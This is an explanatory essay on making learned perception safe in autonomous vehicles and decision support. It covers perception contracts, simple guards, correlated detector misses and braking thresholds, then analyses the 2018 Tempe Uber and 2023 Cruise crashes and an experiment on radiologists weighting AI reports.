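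The main test was a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres out. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. Over 12 rounds, an algorithm removed combinations of daylight and sun angle until it could prove that the aircraft would land safely in the rest. All 30 test landings in the remaining conditions were safe, compared with 2 of 10 in the rejected conditions. One rejected set of conditions had almost ideal daylight, but glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points.

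The proof assumes that every perception report conforms to the contract. Li and colleagues aimed for 90 per cent conformance and measured 92.4 per cent on 40,000 samples. In the 30 test landings, 410 of roughly 30,000 reports fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing, so the theorem did not strictly apply to an average landing. The evidence of safety is that all 30 landings succeeded, which is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. In a second test, with a drone that flies through gates, the researchers aimed for only 70 per cent because the drone's perception was so sensitive. They also sampled along the planned course, because the drone's position estimate depends on earlier images as well as the current one, so a new course would need a new contract.

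### Correcting reports on the road

A contract starts from the true state, which a car on the road does not know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, turn it round. For each report y, they consider all the states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y lies in M(x)

The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the true one. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, had already used such a set to land a quadcopter safely in a task that failed without it.

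Miao and colleagues studied a car that keeps its lane and follows another car. Their control loop has three parts:

- The plant is the physical system, here the two cars and the road. Its next state depends on its present state and on the controller's action.
- The perception map turns the state, together with the weather and light, into a report. Two neural networks estimate the car's angle to the lane, its offset from the centre and its distance to the car ahead.
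- The controller turns the report into steering, throttle and braking.

The loop must keep the car out of the unsafe set, which contains every state in which the car has left its lane or is within one vehicle length of the car ahead.

The proof also uses a region R of safe states and makes three assumptions. The first is that the controller always keeps the car in R when it receives perfect reports. The second is that the contract holds, so the true state is always in M⁻¹(y). The third is that a risk score ranks the states so that any action that keeps the car in R from a riskier state also keeps it in R from every less risky one.

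Suppose the car is in R, 16 metres behind a lorry, and the perception map reports 20 metres. Gaps from 14 to 23 metres could have produced this report. The corrector picks the riskiest of these states that lies in R, say 14 metres, and passes that figure to the controller. By the first assumption, the controller brakes hard enough that a car 14 metres behind the lorry would stay in R. By the second, the true gap of 16 metres was among the candidates, so it can't be riskier than the one chosen. By the third, the same braking keeps the real car in R, and the same argument then applies to the new state.

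The assumption about risk suits braking better than steering. If the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge may take it over the other. Ranking the possible states by distance from the centre cannot prevent this. Miao and colleagues set the weights in their risk score by trial and error.

Tests in the CARLA simulator covered all 54 combinations of three steering methods, three road shapes and six kinds of weather. With perfect reports, every run was safe. With learned perception, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those 33 runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect reports.

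| Steering method | Unsafe runs with learned perception | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (aims at a point ahead on the path) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (uses heading and offset from the path) | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified geometric steering | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues found that in all 12 remaining failures, the true state had at some point been outside the estimated set. They had learned these sets from 5,000 examples, and on new data the sets contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The rescued runs probably included some such misses too. The three steering methods used the same networks and correction, but their results differed widely. Some methods may tolerate misses better, or steer the car into fewer states where misses are common. Either way, engineers could not have predicted the results from the 91.2 per cent figure alone.

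In keeping perception separate from decision-making, the method has one clear advantage over the risk term that Corso and colleagues added to their training loss. The corrector assesses danger and leaves the network's own output unchanged, so other components can still use that output.

### Guards that need to see

These proofs all need a bound on a learned network's errors, and engineers can only estimate that bound from samples. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to trust the network as little as possible. In their approach, a complex system proposes actions and a guard overrides it when necessary. The guard is simple enough for engineers to understand almost completely.

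Testing alone cannot replace that understanding. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 115,000 years of operation. Nuclear plants instead use layered systems. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when conditions leave a safe range, and a shutdown system provides the final guarantee. The limitation system does not have to be perfect, because its purpose is to make shutdowns rare.

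A guard works well if it can measure the danger without learned perception. For example, conventional navigation software can check an unmanned aircraft's position and turn it back to keep it inside a set block of airspace. A car's guard has a harder task because it needs the locations of other people and vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several designs, which differ mainly in where the guard gets this information.

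| The guard's source of information | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The main system's report | no second perception system to build | an object missing from the report is missing for both |
| Radar and conventional software | engineers can verify it | late, abrupt interventions that cover only some hazards |
| A second learned perception system | can detect danger earlier | hard to verify, and may miss the same objects |

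Automatic emergency braking is a familiar guard of the second kind. In tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, current versions helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A simple guard can also undo a good decision. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes a car that moves over to give a cyclist room, after which a lane-keeping guard steers it back towards the cyclist.

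A more capable guard would have to check the whole plan several moments ahead, which requires a detailed picture of the road. Jha and colleagues see a dilemma here. If conventional software could build a good enough picture, the main system could use that software too. If only a learned network can build it, engineers still have to verify a learned network, probably one that has had less money and testing than the main system's.

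Bloomfield and Rushby propose making perception work by prediction. The system keeps a model of the road, predicts what the sensors should detect next, and treats a large error as a sign that something needs attention. This uses the accumulated evidence better than starting afresh with each image, but they note that if the sensors' software cannot detect white lorries against clouds, the model will contain no such lorry, the system will predict none, and the next image will appear to confirm the prediction. They therefore keep a simple, verified backup behind all the learned layers, or several backups for different kinds of road, and rely on the learned layers only to make crude interventions by the backup rare.

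### Two detectors and the same hard objects

A second learned detector helps less when both detectors tend to miss the same objects. If each misses 1 object in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same object only once in a million. But some objects are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 1 object in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because of low sun or an unusual shape, and that each detector misses half of the hard ones. Even if the detectors miss hard objects independently of each other, both will miss at least 1 object in 4,000.

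| Kind of object | Number | Missed by the first detector | Missed by the second detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 500 | 500 | about 0.25 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 250 |

Each detector still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, but together they miss 1 in 4,000, which is 250 times the rate that multiplication suggests. The table even assumes that the detectors fail independently within each row. In general,

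chance that both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the objects that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other. In the extreme case, both miss exactly the same objects, and the second detector adds nothing.

A guard matters only when the main system has failed. In the table, the second detector misses 250 of the 1,000 objects that the first one missed. It fails as a guard 25 per cent of the time, although its miss rate when tested alone would be 0.1 per cent.

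Engineers have to test the detectors together to find their joint miss rate. Supporting a joint rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million objects without a joint miss, while supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 for a single detector takes about 3,000 without a miss. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the detectors' individual rates. They see no feasible way to verify that the detectors fail independently and no strong reason to expect it. They add that difficult cases do not seem to run out as engineers collect more of them.

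Jha and colleagues think it more plausible that different kinds of sensor, such as cameras and radar, fail independently. Even then, the software has to combine their data well. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and it discarded the record of her movement each time, so it never correctly predicted her path.

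### A checker around an end-to-end driver

Engineers can also put a guard around an end-to-end driving system. SafetyNet (2022) uses simple rules to alter a neural network's planned path if the path is physically impossible, breaks a traffic rule or is likely to end in a collision. Some newer designs use models that process both images and language for this checking. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, decided against such models because they can be slow and may describe things that are not there.

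The researchers' own checker monitors TransFuser++, an end-to-end driver. The checker draws a map that marks high risk near other road users, at the edge of the road and at junctions where the car must give way. If the highest risk along the driver's planned path exceeds a threshold, a conventional planner takes over and looks for the path with the least risk. In the test, another vehicle ran a red light at a junction. The researchers varied the vehicle's speed and type, the junction, and when the vehicle appeared, for a total of 160 runs per system.

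| System | Collisions with the other vehicle | Collisions with trees or fences |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 48 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ with the checker | 5 | 7 |
| TransFuser v6, a newer driver, alone | 8 | 0 |

Janssen and colleagues report an 89 per cent reduction in collisions with vehicles. Including collisions with trees and fences, the total fell 75 per cent, from 48 to 12. All seven new collisions happened at one junction, where the backup planner tried to avoid the other vehicle with a sharper turn than the car could make. The newer driver had fewer collisions in total with no checker. The study did not test the newer driver with the checker, so it does not show whether a checker still helps once the driver improves.

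The experiment also provides little evidence about failures that the checker shares with TransFuser++. The checker took the positions of other vehicles from TransFuser++'s detections, so a vehicle that TransFuser++ failed to detect would also be missing from the risk map. The simulator supplied the true speeds, the map and whether a vehicle was an ambulance. The results therefore support the checking rules when most of their information is correct, but a car on the road would have to get that information from learned perception. The checker and backup planner also ran slower than real time.

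### The distance from safety-critical standards

The US National Academies conclude in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards. Training usually minimizes the average error, so a network can become more accurate on common cases while becoming less accurate on rare ones, and nobody can guarantee the same performance in all operating conditions. The conformance figures of 91 and 92 per cent are per report, so they cannot be compared directly with a failure rate per hour, but they roughly indicate how far the proofs are from covering every case.

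Restricting a car to easy conditions helps only if the car can recognize them. A system designed for motorways in clear daylight needs a fog detector, and if that detector uses learned perception, its errors can let the car keep driving when it should stop. The National Academies warn that engineers cannot fully check a detector for unfamiliar objects before release, because they would have to assume that the unfamiliar objects in their tests resemble the ones the car will meet later.

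Their recommendations support much of the case for separation. They want each learned component to report calibrated uncertainty and the decision system to act on it, for instance by slowing down until a distant object becomes recognizable. But they also want lower error rates where errors do more harm, and suggest training methods that take that harm into account. The perception team would then need to know how harmful different errors are, and would have to recalibrate the network after this training.

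### What a narrow report leaves out

The standard objection to this separation is that a perception report narrow enough to check will omit something the planner needs. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) gives the example of a person walking beside a bicycle. A network might assign a probability of 0.55 to "cyclist", 0.40 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "car". If it reports only the most likely label, the planner is wrongly told that the person is a cyclist. The paper proposes reporting the smallest set of labels whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. At 95 per cent, the set is "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and if the probabilities are calibrated, an action that is safe for both will be safe at least 95 per cent of the time.

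A wider report may make the car needlessly cautious, and there may be no action that is safe for every label in the set. At 99.9 per cent, the set in this example would also include "car". Wider reports are also harder to verify, because a proof has to bound the error in every quantity the planner uses.

Engineers can avoid part of this trade-off by giving the planner and the checker different information. In the system that Janssen and colleagues tested, TransFuser++ plans from all the information in its network, while the checker uses a short list of objects and their positions. The network produces this list as a side task and does not plan from it, so keeping the list short does not make ordinary driving worse. But this also means that testing the list verifies only the checker's information, since the list can correctly include a pedestrian whom the planned path does not take into account.

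The guard can then enforce only rules about things on its list. The rule about giving way to ambulances requires telling them apart from other vehicles, which most end-to-end drivers do not do, so Janssen and colleagues had to take that information from the simulator.

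## What is left of the separation when a report triggers an action automatically?

The checker that Janssen and colleagues tested handed the car to a backup planner whenever the risk along the planned path exceeded a threshold. Many safety devices follow a fixed rule of this kind. Engineers choose a threshold t in advance, and from then on

action = brake if the report is at least t, otherwise carry on

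The choice depends on nothing else, so the car brakes for exactly those images for which the perception system reports t or more. The decision system is now a single number, the threshold t, so an engineer who wants to know in which scenes the car will brake has to study the perception system. Knowing that it is calibrated isn't enough, because a detector that always reports the average frequency is calibrated, but the car will never brake if that frequency is below t.

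### What an error costs

Under a fixed rule, an error matters only if the report and the true probability p fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The car then takes the worse action, and the loss is the difference between the expected costs of braking and of carrying on. With the threshold set by the cost formula, this difference simplifies to

extra expected cost = |p − t| × (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

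For the car that loses 1 by a needless stop and 1,000 by hitting a pedestrian, t is about 0.001.

| True probability | Report | Effect on the action | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | none, the car brakes | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | none, the car brakes | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | brakes when it should carry on | 0.9 |
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | carries on when it should brake | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | carries on when it should brake | 19 |

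The largest error in the table, 0.2, is harmless, while an error of 0.0015 costs as much as a needless stop.

Parts of the separation can survive an automatic trigger. If the report is still a probability, engineers can change the threshold without retraining the detector. For instance, on an icy road where a needless stop is ten times as harmful, they can raise it from about 0.001 to about 0.01. Other information can override the report if something in the car supplies it in time. Engineers can also keep how harmful each kind of error is out of the perception system's training, so that a report of 0.02 still means a chance of one in fifty.

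### Ten judgements a second

A fixed rule applies to every report, and a car's detector produces many of them. Ngo (2021) points out in *Is ML Algorithm-based Perception Safe?* that a detector running ten times a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour. At Ngo's example accuracy of 90 per cent, at least one error an hour is practically certain.

A much better detector still causes trouble. If it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 judgements, and each false alarm triggers a stop, then

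36,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.36 needless stops an hour

or about one every three hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving for ten hours a day, would make about 3,600 needless stops a day, some of them with a lorry close behind. To get down to one needless stop in 1,000 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to be 1 in 36 million.

Perfect calibration would not solve the problem either. Of the scenes given a pedestrian probability of exactly 0.001, 999 in 1,000 would contain no pedestrian, and a car with that threshold would brake for all of them. It brakes at such low probabilities, mostly needlessly, because its designers said that a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If they find the stops intolerable, either that ratio was wrong or hard braking is too crude a response to a one-in-1,000 chance.

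The open way to reduce needless stops is to raise the threshold, because anyone who reads the setting can work out the trade-off and object to it. At 0.05, the car brakes as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a needless stop. Designers can also require several alarms in a row. If errors in successive images were independent, requiring two alarms would cut needless stops from one every three hours to one every 280,000 hours or so. But an odd reflection that causes a false alarm in one image will often cause one in the next five as well, and in those cases a second alarm adds little evidence. Waiting for each extra image also delays braking by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels two metres.

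A fixed delay before braking is harder to justify. It holds back a report of 0.999 for as long as a report of 0.001, so it doesn't correspond to any ratio between the harm of failing to brake and the harm of braking needlessly. It makes sense only if something useful happens during the delay, such as a better look at the object or a driver taking over.

### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber test car that kept changing its victim's label had a delay of this kind. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, with an operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software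 did.

The software gave each detected object a label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The label usually came with a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. The software predicted each object's path from its goal and earlier positions. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

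| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other by turns | next lane and stationary by turns | none |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
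| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | one-second pause before any braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | audible alert and gradual slowing |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | operator takes the wheel |

The small drop in speed before the alert came from a right turn that the car was due to make further on.

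The labels were wrong throughout, which is a failure of perception, but that need not have been fatal. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected the woman repeatedly as she crossed the road, and a record of those positions would have shown her heading for the car's lane whatever label the software gave her. The report's format discarded that record. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from their movement, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure that movement.

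When the radar first detected her, the car was about 108 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 1.8 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the maximum Uber allowed its software to use. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, made in hindsight, but the distances make it plausible.

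The decision rule had separate faults, including a delay in braking that applied only to the most urgent hazards. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that the delay was meant to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

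If the hazard was still there after the one second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The rule treated a collision at 39 mph as no worse than one at 10 mph.

The report was finally good enough to act on 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rough calculation shows that the decision rule wasted most of its value. When the pause began, the car was doing 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. Tempe police calculated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Because brakes take time to respond, the car would probably still have hit her, but far more slowly than it did.

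Uber had put its concern about false alarms into the braking rule, not the labels, so it could change the rule without retraining a detector. It did this after the crash, and the revised software brakes as hard as it is allowed to even if that can only soften a collision. The car lacked an override that worked in time. Uber relied on the operator, but the software didn't alert her when it began suppressing braking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

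### San Francisco, October 2023

Five years later, a robotaxi's automatic response lacked a delay it needed. On 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in San Francisco against the signal. She passed through the lane of a driverless car operated by Cruise and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

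Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report on these events with a California regulator, including a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise had hired. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines scattered through that filing.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
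| −2.0 | the Cruise car's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | she lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.41 | the software predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.25 | the software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | the car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | the left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | the car stops |
| 1.83 | the car begins to pull over |
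| 3.8 | the left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| within 5 | remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | the car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph.

The software responded to a collision by following a chain of fixed rules. It declared a collision when readings from several sources exceeded a threshold that varied with the circumstances. It then estimated the collision's severity and whether the impact was at the front, rear or side, and used these estimates to select a manoeuvre. For a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side impact, it was to pull over in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

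The software located the impact using the position where it had tracked the object just before. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software placed her at the side. The car's map also had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place. The car was already in that lane, which should have satisfied the rule, but it drove on to look for a better spot.

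When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that was not a motor vehicle as a possible person. Cruise's consultants found that unsteady labels, which had been so damaging in Tempe, made no difference to what the car did after the impact because of this coarse grouping. The judgement about harm that the designers had built into the report made the car safer in this respect.

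The perception system did rather well before the collision. It tracked the woman for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the system's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked each path only against the Cruise car's own route, so the possible collision in the next lane did not affect the car's speed.

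Koopman also criticizes the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. It accelerated because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman objects to the action because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and accelerating left the car less time to deal with surprises. Better perception would not have fixed this, since the car's decision rule allowed it to use up its safety margin whenever a prediction had high enough confidence.

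### One component for judging and choosing

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a "Collision Detection Subsystem" that both detected collisions and chose the response. The two functions were therefore not even in separate modules, which is the weakest kind of separation. The subsystem's severity levels also ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure somebody, so its description of what had happened included a judgement about harm.

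The combination makes the recall hard to interpret. Cruise said that with the updated subsystem, the car would have stayed where it was. This could mean that the new software locates impacts correctly, or that it still makes the same mistake but the car no longer pulls over after a side impact with a person. The first change would help with one unusual position of the body, and the second whenever the software misjudged where somebody was. Cruise entered "NR", for "not reported", in the form's field for the cause of the defect.

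The recall was also narrower than regulators' concerns. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians in the road. It had received two reports of crashes and found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall covered only what a car does after a collision, not the kind of acceleration Koopman criticizes.

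### Correcting one fault at a time

Both accidents combined failures of perception, of the report's format and of the decision rule.

| Where the fault lay | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | wrong and changing labels | wrong location of the impact, wrong lane edge on the map |
| Format of the report | no record of movement after a change of label | a single impact location, with no probability of a person under the car |
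| Decision rule | one-second pause, no hard braking just to soften a collision | immediate pull-over after a collision with a possible person |

In Tempe, correcting only the decision rule would probably have reduced the speed of the impact, while correcting only the format would have given the car several more seconds and might have prevented the impact altogether. In San Francisco, correcting the decision rule alone would have prevented the dragging. If a car stays still after hitting a possible person until somebody has checked the scene, it does no further harm by misjudging the side of the impact or the edge of the lane.

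Both formats lost evidence the car had already collected. In Tempe, a change in the woman's label erased the record of her earlier movements. In San Francisco, the software lost track of a woman who had just been hit a few metres away, and its picture of the street no longer included her. A belief state combines all the evidence so far, so it would have treated her disappearance very differently.

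Suppose that, just after the impact, there is a 50 per cent chance that she is under the car, where the sensors can't detect her, and a 50 per cent chance that she is somewhere in view, where they would detect her nine times in ten. The sensors detect nobody. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is under the car becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

Detecting nobody after the collision is strong evidence that she is in the one place the sensors cannot cover. In a report that lists only detected objects, the same result looks like an empty street. (The car's left-hand camera did show her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.) Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it.

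### When a direct link saves lives

Designers of automatic braking have a good reply to much of this. In an emergency there is no time to weigh anything, and a crude link that acts at once will save people whom a more careful system would hit. The timings in the San Francisco case support them. Exponent's analysis, which Cruise filed, estimates that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from the car's speed. The Nissan struck the woman only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so a human driver would probably have hit her too.

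An automatic system could have done better. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had ordered braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. No system reacts instantly, but one that had started to slow when the Nissan hit her would have had two seconds to spare. Exponent still concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. Koopman advises readers to assume that the filing presents events as favourably to Cruise as possible.

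The car was late because its software was slow to predict the collision, not because the link from report to action was slow. The software made that prediction 0.37 seconds after the woman landed, and no link, however fast, could have acted on it sooner. The command to brake came only 0.16 seconds after the prediction.

Tempe provides a more direct comparison, because the Volvo had left the factory with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever the car drove itself. The reasons the two companies gave the NTSB were that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and that the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and begun to brake 1.4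 seconds before it, slightly earlier than Uber's software recognized an emergency. In 17 of the 20 simulations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results should be discounted somewhat because the manufacturer ran the simulation, assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and had the woman walk in a straight line at a steady pace. The outcomes are also slightly better than the system's stated limits suggest. Under those limits, its pedestrian braking worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by up to 28 mph, which would leave an impact at about 15 mph in the cases where the car didn't miss her. The tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite found clear limits in newer systems too. Even so, switching the system off without a full replacement was a mistake. The NTSB found that doing so removed a layer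 of safety, and Uber later made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving.

Volvo's design also shows how a direct link can keep needless stops rare. The system first gives a warning, which is less disruptive than braking if it turns out to be mistaken. It brakes about a second later, when the evidence is stronger and the driver has little time left to act. Uber's delay was also supposed to allow time for better evidence. But Volvo's system is designed to brake while braking can still help, whereas Uber's delay began when the car was already too close to stop within its own limits.

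The case for acting at once therefore depends on how much harm a delay would do. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres during a second's delay, and a needless stop is usually much less harmful than hitting somebody. In the San Francisco pull-over, by contrast, the car was stationary, and waiting would only have blocked a lane for longer. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should move only when the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 0.001. No sensible estimate could have been that low just after the car had run over something it was treating as a possible person.

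Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way. Koopman notes that robotaxis stranded in traffic had already brought the company intense criticism. But the car waited only a twentieth of a second before it moved again, and it was already pulling over by the time remote staff were watching and listening, within five seconds of the impact.

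## Does a human between report and action preserve the separation?

In Tempe, Uber relied on its operator to overrule the software, and she was looking at her phone. A person with minutes or weeks to decide has a better chance. Ideally, a doctor, a detective or a loan officer will weigh the report against other evidence, consider how bad each mistake would be in this case, and then choose. This is how Harrell wants medicine to work. When people decide this way, the separation is real, because the same report can lead to different actions for good reasons.

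The person can undermine the separation by giving the report too much weight (automation bias) or too little (automation neglect). Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 20 per cent and should order more tests if it is above 33 per cent. An AI system then reports on evidence she has not seen. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that report is if the patient has the disease than if not. Under-weighting the report amounts to raising this ratio to a power below 1, and over-weighting it to a power above 1.

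| Likelihood ratio of the AI's report | Correct probability | With a weight of 0.26 | With a weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% (no tests) | 22% (no tests) | 36% (tests) |
| 4 | 50% (tests) | 26% (no tests) | 80% (tests) |

With a weight of 0.26, the doctor wrongly omits the tests in the lower row, but she would have omitted them without the AI too. With a weight of 2, she orders needless tests in the upper row that she would not have ordered on her own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, someone whose only error is to under-weight the AI never decides worse with it than without it, while someone who over-weights it sometimes does.

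### Radiologists with and without AI

Agarwal and colleagues also ran the largest experiment of this kind on professional radiologists. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past cases at Stanford's hospitals. They independently varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Some radiologists read each of their cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings.

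The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays without clinical histories. The researchers told the radiologists that it used only the image and showed them fifty examples of its output. They also offered some radiologists a $120 bonus under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, but this made no significant difference. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgement of five chest specialists.

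On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85, and a statistical model that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' reached 0.88, so the AI could have added something to the radiologists' evidence. But giving radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their answers moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help, reducing the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4 per cent.

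The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's report improved decisions when it gave high confidence that a condition was absent, and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also made them worse when the radiologist was already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there. Under-weighting the report can't explain these losses, because it never makes decisions worse than having no report.

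### Counting the same shadow twice

To find the explanation, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probability with the AI to the same radiologist's probability without it. The model that fitted best was

log odds with AI = 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

Correct updating would give both terms a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own judgement nearly full weight and the AI's report about a quarter. They also wrongly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. The likelihood ratio that best predicted their answers was the one that assumes independence.

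Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow is four times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability at 31 per cent. If the AI has seen only the same shadow, its report adds no information, and the probability should stay there. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would reach 41 per cent by the formula above. If the AI had instead found new evidence with the same likelihood ratio, the correct probability would have been 64 per cent, but the radiologist would still have reached 41.

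The difference affects whether further tests are worthwhile. The radiologists' recommendations implied that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a miss, so tests are worthwhile only when the probability is above about 33 per cent. At 41 per cent, the radiologist orders tests, but they are not worthwhile if the AI saw only the shadow.

Double counting can push a belief in the wrong direction. An AI report of 30 per cent is above the 10 per cent average, so on its own it is evidence for the condition. But if the AI usually reports 60 per cent for images with such a shadow, a report of 30 per cent is evidence against the condition. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to a radiologist's belief, and measured the AI's actual effect in each group.

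| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict when the AI was added |
|---|---|---|
| right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| right direction, but further than the evidence warrants | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Negative numbers mean better accuracy, and the average distance in the whole experiment was 0.22. The three effects, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero.

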